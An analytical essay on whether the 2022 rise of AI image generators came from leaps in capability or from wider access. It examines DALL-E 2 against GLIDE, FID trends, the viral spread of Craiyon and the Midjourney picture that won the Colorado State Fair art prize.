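Judges clearly preferred DALL-E 2 to GLIDE only for diversity. They slightly preferred GLIDE for realism, but with the better prior, the interval for DALL-E 2's share of preferences runs from 45.8 to 52.0 per cent, so this is a tie. They also preferred GLIDE for caption match, where the interval stays below 50 per cent, so GLIDE was probably better at drawing what the caption asked for. Ramesh and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 was also worse than GLIDE at giving each of several objects its own colour.

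Guidance, the technique that exaggerates the caption's influence on the picture, explains that win. Ramesh and colleagues asked both models for a green vase of red roses and turned the guidance up. GLIDE's pictures became more realistic but also more alike, converging on one camera angle, size and set of colours. DALL-E 2's pictures improved in lighting and shadow while their content stayed varied, because the prior had fixed a different embedding for each picture before guidance acted on the decoder.

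The team had chosen each model's settings to maximise realism, which could have made the diversity comparison unfair to GLIDE, so they also ran GLIDE at several strengths of guidance. At a strength of 2, GLIDE came very close to DALL-E 2 on realism and caption match but still produced less varied images, so DALL-E 2's advantage in diversity is real.

Four of the five people who wrote the DALL-E 2 paper had also worked on GLIDE, and they had good reason to want the new model to do better, so a result that favors the old one is more believable. But the test covers a research version of DALL-E 2. OpenAI separately trained a production version with models of a similar size, for longer and on a larger collection of pictures filtered for beauty and safety. The paper's showpiece images come from that version, and the people admitted in 2022 used a product rather than the research model. The production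 version may well have made better-looking pictures, but the test didn't measure the difference.

*DALL·E 2*, the web page OpenAI used to introduce the model, leaves out GLIDE and compares DALL-E 2 with the DALL-E of January 2021. Judges who compared 1,000 images from each preferred the new model 88.8 per cent of the time for realism and 71.7 per cent for caption match. GLIDE had scored 87 and 69 per cent against DALL-E's best attempts. Each figure comes from 1,000 comparisons, so chance alone could explain both differences. The two tests may have used different settings, but taken at face value they agree with the direct comparison. Nearly all of the improvement that OpenAI advertised in April 2022 was already in GLIDE, but people who knew only the first DALL-E saw fifteen months of progress at once.

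### The step measured against the trend

FID scores can be used to estimate roughly whether DALL-E 2 arrived ahead of schedule. The zero-shot score on MS-COCO captions fell from about 28 for DALL-E to 12.24 for GLIDE in about 11.5 months, then to 10.39 for DALL-E 2 in about 3.5 months.

Earlier rate = (28 − 12.24) ÷ 11.5 ≈ 1.37 points a month

Size of the last step = (12.24 − 10.39) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 1.3 months

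DALL-E 2's improvement equaled about 1.3 months of progress at the earlier rate but took 3.5 months. Its discontinuity, as AI Impacts defines it, was therefore about minus two months.

A straight line may be the wrong trend for a score that can't go below zero, because each further point is likely to be harder to gain. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps are equal percentage reductions:

Size of the last step = 11.5 × ln(12.24 ÷ 10.39) ÷ ln(28 ÷ 12.24) ≈ 2.3 months

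This is still less than 3.5. A generator that followed the trend would have scored about 7.4 in April 2022 if the trend were a straight line, or 9.5 if it were logarithmic. DALL-E 2 scored worse than both.

DALL-E's score is the weakest part of the calculation. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the DALL-E paper, gives it only in a chart, and the text says just that it is within two points of the best earlier model. The chart has several scores because the team blurred the pictures to different degrees before computing FID. They also found that the score improved when CLIP had more pictures to choose from. The choice of test conditions affects the result more than rounding does, since a true score of 27 or 29 would change the answer by only a few days. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, list DALL-E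 at 17.89. With that figure, the earlier rate drops to about half a point a month, and DALL-E 2's step amounts to 3.8 months on the straight line or 5 on the logarithmic scale, which puts it slightly ahead of the trend.

The earlier rate comes from two points, so the calculation assumes steady progress between them. LAFITE's score suggests that almost all of the fall came with GLIDE. At the slow pace before GLIDE, about a tenth of a point a month, DALL-E 2's step would equal around a year and a half of progress. The series can't show whether GLIDE was itself a jump. If it was, DALL-E 2 could fairly be described as a small step shortly after a large one.

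On the straight line, even a perfect score of 0 would have counted as only nine months of progress from GLIDE, but a new generator could still beat the trend by a wide margin. DALL-E 2 was the best published generator for only a few weeks before Saharia and colleagues at Google introduced Imagen in May 2022 and reported a score of 7.27. In a month or two, Imagen improved on DALL-E 2 by more than DALL-E 2 had improved on GLIDE. People also preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts written by the Google team. The team ran that test itself, but the result agrees with the FID score.

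DALL-E 2 was not far ahead of its rivals in April 2022. Because OpenAI's training pictures overlapped with MS-COCO's test photographs, Ramesh and colleagues also list FID scores (lower is better) computed without the overlapping photographs. By this measure, GLIDE scored 12.89 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.87. Make-A-Scene, which another team had described in March 2022, scored 11.84, so about half of the improvement over GLIDE had appeared before DALL-E 2.

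### What FID misses

All these calculations assume that a lower FID means better pictures, but several studies cast doubt on that. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which introduced a collection of users' choices between generated images, includes a test in which people judged pictures made from 100 MS-COCO captions. The correlation between the FID ranking of the generators and the human ranking was −0.900, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 perfect disagreement, so generators with better FID scores tended to make pictures that people liked less. *Human Preference Score* (2023) found that pictures users had chosen got about the same FID as pictures they had rejected. Neither result justifies reversing the FID ranking, but a two-point gap between DALL-E 2 and GLIDE says little about how people would compare their pictures.

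Ramesh and colleagues note that FID heavily penalises a lack of variety, and the judges in the human test found DALL-E 2 ahead on variety. The improvement from 12.24 to 10.39 may therefore reflect mostly greater diversity and very little added realism. Both scores also come from pictures made with weak guidance (a strength of 1.5 for GLIDE and 1.25 for DALL-E 2), which gives the best FID. Nichol and colleagues had used a strength of 3 when they showed GLIDE's pictures to people, so the published scores are based on pictures that a user would probably not have wanted.

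MS-COCO is also a narrow test. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) argues that the score favours generators trained on short captions and ordinary photographs, which is what MS-COCO consists of. The argument was partly meant to explain a disappointing score for the paper's own model, but it is sound, and it matters for DALL-E 2 because much of what people wanted from it in 2022 was art. Ramesh and colleagues did test artistic prompts. They had GPT-3 write 512 captions for imaginary artworks and trained a program to predict how beautiful people would find the results. Stronger guidance raised the predicted beauty for both DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, but only GLIDE lost variety.

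### The case for a real step

Defenders of the capability explanation can accept all these numbers and still argue that DALL-E 2 was a large advance, because it improved in ways the tests omitted or underweighted.

Resolution is the plainest of these. OpenAI advertised "4x greater resolution", which counts pixels along one side, so each picture had sixteen times as many pixels. At 300 dots per inch, a common standard for printing, a GLIDE picture is about two centimetres wide and a DALL-E 2 picture almost nine, large enough to illustrate a page of a children's book. The human test didn't measure this difference because its judges saw every picture at 256 by 256 pixels, and FID on MS-COCO uses the same size. The larger size was a gain in capability because GLIDE as published didn't produce large pictures, though OpenAI could have attached a similar enlarging network to it. The last one in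 DALL-E 2 doesn't read the caption and only adds sharpness.

Diversity matters more in use than the word suggests. A user of the beta got four pictures per prompt and hoped that one would do. If each picture has a chance p of being good enough, and the four are independent of one another, then

Chance of at least one good picture = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

With p at 16 per cent, the chance is about 50 per cent. If the four pictures are nearly identical, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays close to 16 per cent. The numbers are invented and real pictures fall between these extremes, but a model can become much more useful by producing more varied pictures, even if no single picture looks more realistic. This is probably the best reason to think the tie on realism understates the step from GLIDE.

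DALL-E 2's editing tools are weaker evidence of a large step, because Nichol and colleagues had already trained GLIDE to fill in erased parts of a picture. They used it to build up a living room, adding a painting, a coffee table and a vase of flowers one after another. DALL-E 2 users could likewise erase part of a picture and describe what should replace it, and from August they could extend a picture beyond its borders. The change in 2022 was that people outside OpenAI could edit pictures this way with a strong model in a web page. Variations of an uploaded picture are more plausibly a new capability, because they depend on the CLIP embedding.

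Even if each of these gains was moderate, they came together, and someone making a picture for a purpose needs several of them at once. An illustrator can't use a realistic image if it's too small to print or shows the wrong thing.

### Threshold or access

The strongest argument for a change in 2022 is that generators crossed a threshold of usefulness, because they could do so without any jump in quality. In the invented example, suppose a user gives up on any generator that fails on more than half of the prompts. If p rises evenly from 8 to 12 to 16 to 20 per cent, the chance of a usable picture goes from 28 to 40 to 50 to 59 per cent. The user rejects the first two versions and keeps the third, even though no single improvement was unusually large.

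This would cause a surge only if many people's thresholds lay close together, but how good a picture must be depends on who wants it and why. VQGAN-CLIP had been good enough for some journal covers, while DALL-E 2 was still not good enough for every book cover. The early user who wrote *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* got recognisable chairs in dozens of art mediums but, despite repeated attempts, could not get the "Otto bicycle" that a friend wanted for a book. If thresholds are this scattered, steady progress should bring in users gradually. The argument works better for one broad use, such as making pictures of ordinary subjects to share with friends, because many people may well have similar standards for it.

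DALL-E 2 doesn't seem to have crossed a threshold in realism. *Photorealism, Bias, and Beyond*, a summary of tests on 26 generators, gives an average realism rating of 4.48 out of 5 for real photographs, while no generator scored above 3. DALL-E 2 was among the best. Saharia and colleagues got a more favourable result for Imagen by asking people to choose between its picture and a real photograph of the same scene. People picked Imagen's 39.5 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart. Imagen was a stronger model and the question was different, so the results needn't conflict. But neither suggests that DALL-E 2's pictures generally passed for photographs.

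What people did with DALL-E 2 is better evidence of its usefulness. Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022) credits the model with the first AI-generated magazine cover, in June, when it was still closed to the public. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* (2022), a post about the research preview, reports that by mid-July more than 3,000 artists from over 118 countries had worked it into their creative process. Users told OpenAI that they planned to make storyboards, game characters and illustrations for newsletters. This shows that the pictures were good enough for some jobs in 2022, but not that GLIDE's were inadequate six months earlier, because nobody outside OpenAI had the chance to test them.

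The waitlist is stronger evidence. OpenAI could invite a million people from it in July, so at least that many had asked to use DALL-E 2 before they had access, most likely because they had seen its pictures. Their demand fits a capability shock or a threshold better than the simplest visibility explanation, in which people respond to a tool once they can try it. But GLIDE never had a waitlist, so we can't know how many people would have joined one. Some of the million may also have applied after using Craiyon, then called DALL-E mini, in June.

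Usage figures from after the launch are less informative than they look. The average user made about 1.3 pictures a day in both September and November, so the total doubled because there were more users, not because each made more pictures. This is consistent with access driving the growth, but also with the price limiting everyone's use, since the free monthly allowance came to only two pictures a day.

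A controlled trial would be the best way to separate the effect of a quality threshold from the effect of access. A company could put GLIDE and DALL-E 2 behind the same web page, assign newcomers to one or the other at random, and count how many still use it after a month. Far more of the DALL-E 2 group should stay if a threshold lay between the two models, while similar numbers should stay in both groups if access was what mattered. Adding the first DALL-E and Imagen would show whether continued use rises smoothly with quality or jumps at one point. OpenAI had three of the four models in 2022, but nobody seems to have published such a trial.

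Records from before and after people got DALL-E 2 could also help. Some people had been making pictures with Dream or NightCafe since 2021, so they already had an easy text-to-image generator. If they suddenly began to sell or publish far more of their work when they got DALL-E 2, better pictures would be the likely reason. If their habits hardly changed and the growth came from newcomers, that would suggest that easier access was the reason. A third kind of evidence is how the public responded to a clearly worse generator on a free web page. If pictures had to be as good as DALL-E 2's before the public cared, that generator should have attracted little interest.

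## Craiyon: a weaker model that millions could use

That generator was DALL-E Mini, which its makers soon renamed Craiyon. In June 2022 social media filled with its nine-panel collages of subjects such as Yoda robbing a liquor store, as Rao recalls in *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker*. Its pictures were much worse than DALL-E 2's, but anyone could make them for free without joining a waitlist. Its popularity seems to strongly support the visibility explanation, but open access can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier version had been online for almost eleven months by then and had drawn little traffic at first.

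### From a three-day training run to 2,000 requests a minute

Boris Dayma, a machine learning engineer, built DALL-E Mini with a small team in July 2021, at a community event organised by Google Cloud and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview for Futurism's *Craiyon Dreams*, he said that OpenAI's DALL-E was the first model to produce "pretty good" pictures from text, but that it was not public. His team tried to reproduce it with far fewer resources.

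The developers described the model in a report, Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*. DALL-E Mini had about 0.4 billion parameters, which by their count made it 27 times smaller than DALL-E. It worked in much the same way, with a VQGAN in place of the dVAE. It used 256 tokens for each picture, a quarter as many as DALL-E, and the team trained it on about 15 million captioned pictures instead of 250 million. Training took three days and would have cost less than $200 if Google had not lent the machines.

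The developers wrote that DALL-E's images were "still of a much higher quality", that their own model could not draw faces or people properly, and that its animals were usually unrealistic. The model drew a good logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado, but it drew nothing relevant for "a logo of a computer" until they changed the wording to "an illustration of a computer". They selected these results by generating 128 pictures for each sample prompt and keeping the eight with the best CLIP scores.

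Dayma kept improving the data and training larger models. The training journal for the largest one, Weights & Biases' *DALL·E Mega*, dates from 12 April 2022. By May, Twitter users could get pictures from an unfinished version by sending a tweet. The developers then began using DALL-E Mega in the public demo while still training it, so that visitors would benefit from each improvement. They had done this by about 7 June, when they began an article about their servers, Weights & Biases' *The Infrastructure Behind Serving DALL·E Mini*. The exact date of the change is unclear, and Hugging Face's *DALL·E Mini Model Card* describes the app as a combination of both models.

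| | July 2021 | Early June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the demo | DALL-E Mini, 0.4 billion parameters | DALL-E Mega, 2.6 billion parameters |
| Training pictures | About 15 million | About 30 million |
| Processors used for training | 8 | 256 |
| Requests | Usually few | 1,200 to 2,000 a minute |
| Longest wait | No figure | About 2 minutes |
| Price | Free | Free |

The request figure is a wide range because the developers found a fault while writing the article. Traffic had levelled off at 1,200 requests a minute, which made them suspicious, and they discovered that their server had reached its limit on open connections. After they raised the limit, traffic settled at around 2,000 a minute. Meanwhile, OpenAI was letting up to 1,000 people a week into DALL-E 2.

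Free access on this scale depended on Google, which lent the processors that made the pictures, while the team paid the other costs. The system still rejected new prompts when about 100 were waiting, to keep the wait near two minutes, and The Daily Dot reported that the site had apparently been inaccessible at times.

Heavy traffic also affected the quality of the pictures. In one version of the system, a machine that received a single prompt made 64 pictures and returned the nine with the best CLIP scores. If four prompts arrived together, it made only 16 for each, so users saw more than half of them. The developers later doubled the number of pictures each machine could make at once. Even so, a visitor at a busy hour in June may have seen less carefully selected pictures than readers of the 2021 report did, which would have hidden some of the model's improvement.

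There is no reliable count of how many pictures people made. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* cites Wired magazine's figure of around 50,000 a day. But at the peak rate of 2,000 requests a minute, 50,000 requests would arrive in 25 minutes, and each successful one returned nine pictures. Some requests failed, many were probably repeat attempts, and the daily figure may come from before the peak. DALL-E 2's testers had made over three million pictures by 18 May, or roughly 70,000 a day. If the low figure is right, the public made fewer pictures a day with DALL-E Mini than a small group of testers made with DALL-E 2. If every request at the peak succeeded, DALL-E Mini made more pictures in under three hours than DALL-E 2 had in its first six weeks. Millions of people could use DALL-E Mini, but these figures are too uncertain to establish that millions did.

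The name changed within weeks of the craze. OpenAI asked for the change to avoid confusion, according to Craiyon's FAQ, as reproduced by the software directory AlternativeTo.

### How far it was below the best

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM) is the best available comparison, and the source of the realism ratings, in which no generator scored above 3 out of 5. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) ran 26 generators on the same prompts with each model's default settings. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate the pictures. At least five workers rated each picture, and each quality was tested on at least 100 pictures. The workers used a five-point scale for caption match, from "does not match at all" to "matches exactly", and another for realism, judging whether a picture was a real photograph or AI-generated.

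The table shows win rates, or the chance that a model outscores another one picked at random from the test. DALL-E Mega's 36 per cent for realism means that it beat nine of its 25 rivals. The percentages in the tests of GLIDE and DALL-E 2 were instead shares of individual comparisons between two models.

| Generator | Caption match | Realism | Knowledge | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 97% | 100% | 95% | 84% |
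| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69% | 88% | 75% | 67% |
| DALL-E Mega | 59% | 36% | 49% | 54% |
| DALL-E Mini | 44% | 28% | 52% | 79% |
| minDALL-E | 15% | 32% | 19% | 48% |
| CogView2 | 7% | 12% | 0% | 55% |

"Knowledge" covers prompts about particular people, places and characters, such as Napoleon Bonaparte, the Sydney Opera House or Super Mario.

DALL-E 2 beat every other model on realism, while DALL-E Mega lost to 16 of them. The gap is smaller for caption match, where DALL-E Mega did better than the average model. The Decoder had a similar impression at the time, reporting that the system's subjects suited the prompts quite well but that the pictures were very blurry and "much worse" than DALL-E's. The beauty ratings put DALL-E Mini close to DALL-E 2 and well ahead of its larger version, but Lee and colleagues warn against strong conclusions from them because taste varies so much among raters.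 On ordinary MS-COCO captions, they found that larger models tended to do better than smaller ones of the same family on every human rating, including beauty.

Win rates also don't show how far apart the models are, since a narrow loss counts as much as a heavy one. DALL-E 2 averaged 4.4 out of 5 for caption match, but the paper doesn't give that score for DALL-E Mini or DALL-E Mega. The published results therefore show that DALL-E Mega was clearly behind DALL-E 2, but not by how many points.

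HEIM's selection of models makes DALL-E Mega look worse than it would have in June 2022, because 16 of the 26 generators are versions of Stable Diffusion or tools built directly on it, and none of these was public yet. Of the models in the test that already existed, DALL-E Mega came second to DALL-E 2 on both caption match and realism. It beat minDALL-E and CogView2, a model from Tsinghua University in China that handles Chinese prompts better than English ones. HEIM did not include GLIDE, VQGAN-CLIP, Midjourney or Imagen, which had beaten DALL-E 2 in Google's test that May. So at least two models of the day were better than DALL-E Mega, but it may well have been the best that the public could try without an invitation, at least for prompts that asked for something specific.

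A joke about Darth Vader ice fishing works only if people can recognise both Darth Vader and the fishing, but the picture may still be funny if it is blurry. On the knowledge prompts, DALL-E Mini and DALL-E Mega were about average for the whole field and far ahead of the other two open models from before the summer of 2022. This could explain why the pictures spread so well despite their poor realism. Calling Craiyon "weaker" is therefore too simple, because it was weak at realism but fairly good at what its users wanted.

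### Why it took almost eleven months

People paid a great deal of attention to Craiyon even though it was weaker than the best models, which counts against the idea that they were responding only to advances in those models. Access clearly mattered, because the better models were "only available to a select few", according to BBC Science Focus' *Dall-E mini*.

But anyone could already use DALL-E Mini in July 2021. The early demo ran on a single server, but its developers recall that the load was usually low at first, so it had room for more visitors than came. Open access alone was not enough to cause a craze. Four other causes could have made the difference, and they were in place at different times.

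| Possible cause | In place from |
|---|---|
| The shared name | July 2021 |
| The grid of nine pictures | Before the larger model; exact date unknown |
| DALL-E 2's publicity and its waitlist | 6 April 2022 |
| The larger model in the demo | Between April and about 7 June 2022 |

Weights & Biases' *Craiyon Image Generator From Text* dates the craze to late May and June. According to Know Your Meme, many of the viral posts came in the days after a Twitter thread with pictures of Queen Elizabeth II. The Daily Dot dates that thread to 4 June.

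The name alone can't explain the timing, because the model had always had it and the first DALL-E was already well known in 2021. It may have helped later, when DALL-E 2 gave people a reason to search for the name. Silicon Republic's *What's DALL-E Mini, the AI image generator taking the internet by storm?* (2022) told readers that the tool was not connected to OpenAI's, and The Decoder complained that many media reports missed this. Even the BBC Science Focus article credits DALL-E 2 with letting "people across the internet" make pictures, shortly before it notes how few could use it. Some people must have used Dayma's model thinking it was OpenAI's new one.

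The grid of nine has a similar problem with dates, because the developers' first system for serving the model already returned the best nine pictures. But the grid helps to explain how a weak generator could please people. In the earlier invented example, four pictures gave a 50 per cent chance of at least one good one, and nine independent pictures would give a 79 per cent chance. Someone who wants a joke may also accept a picture that an illustrator would reject, and a row of failures can be part of the fun. The Daily Dot wrote that DALL-E's images looked better but that DALL-E Mini's were "better suited to Twitter's audience".

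There may have been an audience for such jokes before DALL-E 2. According to The Decoder, a Twitter account called Weird Dall-E, which collected these pictures, dates back to February 2022 and had more than a million followers by the time of the name change. It's unclear from the opening date what the account posted in February or how many people followed it then. If it was already sharing DALL-E Mini's pictures with a small following, the format existed and something else made it popular.

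Of the possible explanations for the demo's popularity, the dates best support DALL-E 2's publicity. The developers' article on their servers mentions "huge spikes" in traffic when DALL-E 2 was released, when Imagen was released shortly afterwards, and when Vinesauce, a group of video game streamers, tested the demo. In the first two cases, people went to the demo after seeing an announcement of a better model that they couldn't use. Confusion with OpenAI's model can't account for all of these visitors, because Imagen had a different name. The DALL-E 2 spike, in April, probably came before the demo had the larger model, since the journal for that model starts six days after OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2. If so, publicity could bring a crowd to the demo even when its pictures hadn't improved.

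This evidence doesn't fully support either explanation of 2022. The visitors came because the best models had improved and the samples were impressive, which suggests a capability shock. But they could act on their curiosity only because a different model was open to everyone. Publicity also doesn't fully explain the timing. The craze of early June came two months after DALL-E 2's unveiling. Imagen's release in late May was much closer, but the developers' article doesn't give the size of any spike.

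According to Texas Public Radio (2022), Dayma thought the project went viral partly because its images had become consistently good enough and partly because they had reached a wide enough audience. His explanation combines the threshold argument with access. He knew the model best, but he also had a stake in its progress. The timing is consistent with his explanation, because the larger model was in the demo by the first week of the craze or very soon after it began.

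HEIM supports this account only modestly. DALL-E Mega's win rate for matching captions was 15 percentage points higher than DALL-E Mini's, but it outscored only two more rivals on realism and did slightly worse on the knowledge prompts, which resemble the jokes people shared. However, Lee and colleagues don't specify which version of DALL-E Mini they tested. If it was a later version trained on better data, the comparison understates the improvement since July 2021, which is the improvement relevant to explaining the delay. The developers wrote that Dayma had "vastly" improved on the first effort.

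The craze may also have started that month by chance. People copy jokes from one another, and a thread that happens to become popular can start a craze that might otherwise have come weeks earlier, weeks later or not at all. The streamers' test shows that a single outside event could send a large crowd to the demo. Because there was only one craze, its exact timing is weak evidence for any cause that was present throughout the spring.

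DALL-E 2's publicity and its waitlist probably did most to end the delay. The better model is a plausible second cause. The name and the grid could have amplified the interest, but they existed too early to have started it. The developers logged traffic to the demo, so a full daily record might separate the two main causes. If requests rose and stayed higher after DALL-E Mega replaced the smaller model, in a week without news about DALL-E 2 or Imagen, that would suggest better pictures were the cause. The article on the servers doesn't mention the switch among its examples of traffic spikes, but it didn't list every spike.

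## Midjourney and the Colorado State Fair prize

People used Craiyon mostly for jokes, but some Midjourney users were making pictures that could pass for finished paintings. At the end of August 2022, one of these pictures won an art prize. The win is weaker evidence of a leap in capability than it sounds, because the contest was small and for amateurs, and the winner had chosen his entry from a very large number of attempts.

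Midjourney is both a small company and the name of its image generator, a diffusion model. The company opened its beta to the public in July 2022 but published no paper on the model. Users typed the command "/imagine" and a description in Discord, and about a minute later got a grid of four pictures. They could then ask for four variations on one picture or an enlarged version of it.

### Eleven entrants and two judges

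Jason Allen ran a tabletop game company in Colorado. In the New York Times column *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*, Roose (2022) reports that Allen wanted to know how the new generators compared with the artists he hired, and that he was invited to Midjourney's Discord server that summer. He had already tried Dream and NightCafe, two easy tools from 2021, but Midjourney obsessed him. He already had an easy generator and seems to have begun exhibiting and selling pictures only when he got a better one, which bears on a question that DALL-E 2's user numbers left open. However, he is only one person, and he had taken up AI art just that year.

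Allen wanted a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing an opera. He wrote a prompt, studied the four pictures Midjourney returned, changed the wording and tried again. He later sued for copyright in the result. In *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) reports 624 rounds over about 114 hours. The hours are a reconstruction, based on one minute for each set of pictures to appear and an average of ten minutes to review it. He gave reporters different figures in 2022. *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*, an article in the art magazine Hyperallergic, reports 80 hours and 900 images, whereas 624 rounds of four would have produced 2,496.

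He enlarged the picture he chose, removed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI, another machine-learning program. AI Business' *Art Generated by AI Wins First Prize at Colorado State Fair* quotes a Discord post in which he said he had refined "at least 10%" of the image in Photoshop. The fair's definition of digitally manipulated photography required edits to more than 10 per cent of a photograph, so he may have had the rules in mind.

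Allen printed three of his pictures on canvas and entered them in the digital category for "emerging artists", meaning students and amateurs. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports that ten other people entered 15 pieces, which makes 18 in all. Hyperallergic reports 21 entries, which may include pieces the fair did not accept. On 29 August the fair announced that Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* had won first place and $300.

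Allen had submitted the picture under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, but both later told Olga Robak, a spokeswoman for the state department that oversees the fair, that they would have given him the prize anyway. One of them, the writer Dagny McKinley, told Hyperallergic that she was attracted to the picture's story, with its actors facing away towards another world. The judges' assurances deserve some caution because they came after the dispute began, when the alternative was to admit a mistake.

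### Calm at the fair, anger online

By 2 September nobody had filed a formal grievance with the fair. Robak considered the label adequate disclosure, and the rules allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology "as part of the creative or presentation process". The woman who came third said that she had no hard feelings. (The fair did have a dispute that week, but it was about goat shearing.)

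The anger came mostly from people who had not been there. Allen announced his win on Midjourney's Discord server, where one user compared it to driving a Lamborghini in a marathon. On 30 August, a Twitter user named Genel Jumalon posted a screenshot of the announcement with a short, profane complaint. The post got almost 90,000 likes and 13,000 retweets. The online magazine Vice ran a story the next day. Roose interviewed Allen by phone and published his column on 2 September, four days after the prize. The popular science site IFLScience repeated what McKinley had told the Washington Post.

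The story became more dramatic as it spread beyond Colorado. Jumalon wrote only that someone had entered "an art competition" with an AI-generated piece and won first prize, without mentioning that it was an amateur category with 11 entrants. Hyperallergic mentioned the small field, but also reported that news of the win had already "set the internet ablaze."

Midjourney had not changed much that week. It had been open to anyone since July, and according to Allen's complaint he made the picture with version 2, which predated the algorithm Midjourney introduced in July. People were therefore reacting to a picture from an outdated model. This fits a visibility shock, although the trigger was a contest result rather than a chance to use the tool. Defenders of the capability explanation can reply that the picture made news only because it was good enough to win. The cause is also harder to isolate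 because Stable Diffusion had come out a week before the prize, giving people another reason to think about image generators.

Some of the anger had little to do with the picture's quality. Commenters objected that generators were trained on artists' work and might take artists' jobs.

### What a prize measures

In the preference tests of GLIDE and DALL-E 2, researchers chose the pictures by a fixed procedure and collected a thousand comparisons for each question. At the fair, two judges made a single decision, and Allen had chosen which of his pictures they saw. If all 18 pieces had been equally good and the judges had picked one at random, Allen's three entries would have given him a one in six chance of winning. His win is therefore weak evidence even that his pictures were better than the others.

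The larger complication is that Allen selected from many images before the judging. If each of n pictures has an independent chance p of being good enough to win, the chance that at least one is good enough is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula used above for four DALL-E 2 pictures. The table gives this chance for three invented values of p. The first column of results counts each of Allen's 624 rounds as a single try, which would be right if the four pictures in a grid were so alike that they succeeded or failed together. The middle column uses the number of images he gave in 2022, and the last counts all four pictures in each grid separately.

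| Share of pictures good enough to win | 624 tries | 900 tries | 2,496 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 9% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 59% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A generator that produced one prizeworthy picture in a thousand would have given Allen roughly an even chance or better of getting one. It would have given a newcomer who typed one prompt and got four pictures a chance of 0.4 per cent at most. The prize doesn't show whether a generator nearly always fails or succeeds one time in a hundred, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted a picture quickly.

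The tries were not really independent, because Allen learned from them. He says in the complaint that he noted the effect of each word and its position, and worked out which parts of his instructions Midjourney ignored. If each of the first 524 tries had a one in 1,000 chance of success, and practice raised that to one in 100 for each of the last hundred, the chance of at least one success would rise from 46 to 78 per cent. In that case, some of the credit belongs to his skill. He also told Hyperallergic that he had made an encyclopedia to "train" Midjourney on more than 700 artists. Users could not train the model, so he probably meant a list of names to try in prompts.

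Selection on this scale depended on speed. Allen's 624 rounds took Midjourney a little over ten hours. VQGAN-CLIP needed almost 16 minutes per picture on the graphics card a free user could easily get, so making the same number of pictures, 2,496, would have taken 27 days of continuous running. Even if the two systems had been equally likely to produce a winner per picture, a patient amateur would have been far more likely to find one with Midjourney. A faster generator can therefore improve the pictures people see even if its average picture is no better.

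None of this makes the win unfair. Allen reasonably argues in the complaint that a photographer may also take hundreds of pictures and keep one. But the Colorado ribbon rewarded the best image that one determined person could make with Midjourney, Photoshop and Gigapixel AI. It doesn't measure the quality of Midjourney's average image, just as a photography prize doesn't measure the quality of a camera's average picture.

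Allen's descriptions of the tool differ. Soon after the win, he told Roose that he couldn't believe what he was seeing, and Roose wrote that Midjourney seemed able to make whatever Allen typed. The complaint describes the work as "tedious, complicated, and often frustrating", and in it Allen compares Midjourney to a cameraman who won't follow instructions. He had a legal interest in the second description, because harder work would strengthen his claim to be the author. Both descriptions may be true, because getting an impressive picture from a generator can be easy even when getting a particular one is hard. Nobody else can check how closely the winning picture followed its prompt, because Allen has refused to disclose the wording.

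The prize is better evidence that the pictures had become good enough for one particular use. The judges saw a large print up close, took it for ordinary digital art and preferred it to the other entries. That would have been less likely with the incoherent, abstract pictures that most people got from public tools in 2021. But nobody seems to have entered one of those in a contest like this, so the standard needed to win may have been lower than the reaction suggested.

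### The portrait that Christie's sold in 2018

A picture made with AI had caused a public stir before. In October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* in New York for $432,500, more than 40 times its high estimate of $10,000. Obvious, a collective of three young Frenchmen, made the blurred portrait with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it on about 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century.

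The sum is far more than Allen's $300 prize, even counting the two prints he sold at the fair for $750 each. But Christie's had advertised the portrait as a work of AI, and the buyer presumably paid for the novelty. The Colorado judges didn't know about the AI when they awarded their prize, so it is better evidence of what generators could do in 2022 than the portrait's price is of what they could do in 2018.

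The public's access to the tools had also changed. The network behind the portrait took no prompt, so someone who wanted to make a similar picture in 2018 had to find code, collect thousands of images and train a model. Obvious had borrowed much of its code from Robbie Barrat, a teenage artist who had shared his work online, and much of the argument after the sale was about how much credit he deserved. That question mattered mainly to the few people who made such art. Illustrators who read about Allen in September 2022 could try Midjourney the same evening, and so could their clients.

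The auction therefore drew attention to AI art when the public lacked access to the tools for making it, and it doesn't seem to have led many people to make AI portraits. This supports the view that access was necessary for the surge of 2022, but the portrait was also much cruder than Allen's picture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of access.

### A disclosure rule and a lawsuit

Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* reports that the fair began requiring artists to disclose whether they had used AI, starting with its 2023 contest. It took longer to settle who had made the winning picture.

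Allen applied to register his copyright on 21 September 2022. He named himself as the only author and did not mention AI, but the examiner knew about Midjourney from press coverage, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Office refused the application in December 2022 and twice more in 2023. It was willing to register the changes Allen had made himself if he gave up his claim to the part Midjourney had generated, but he declined.

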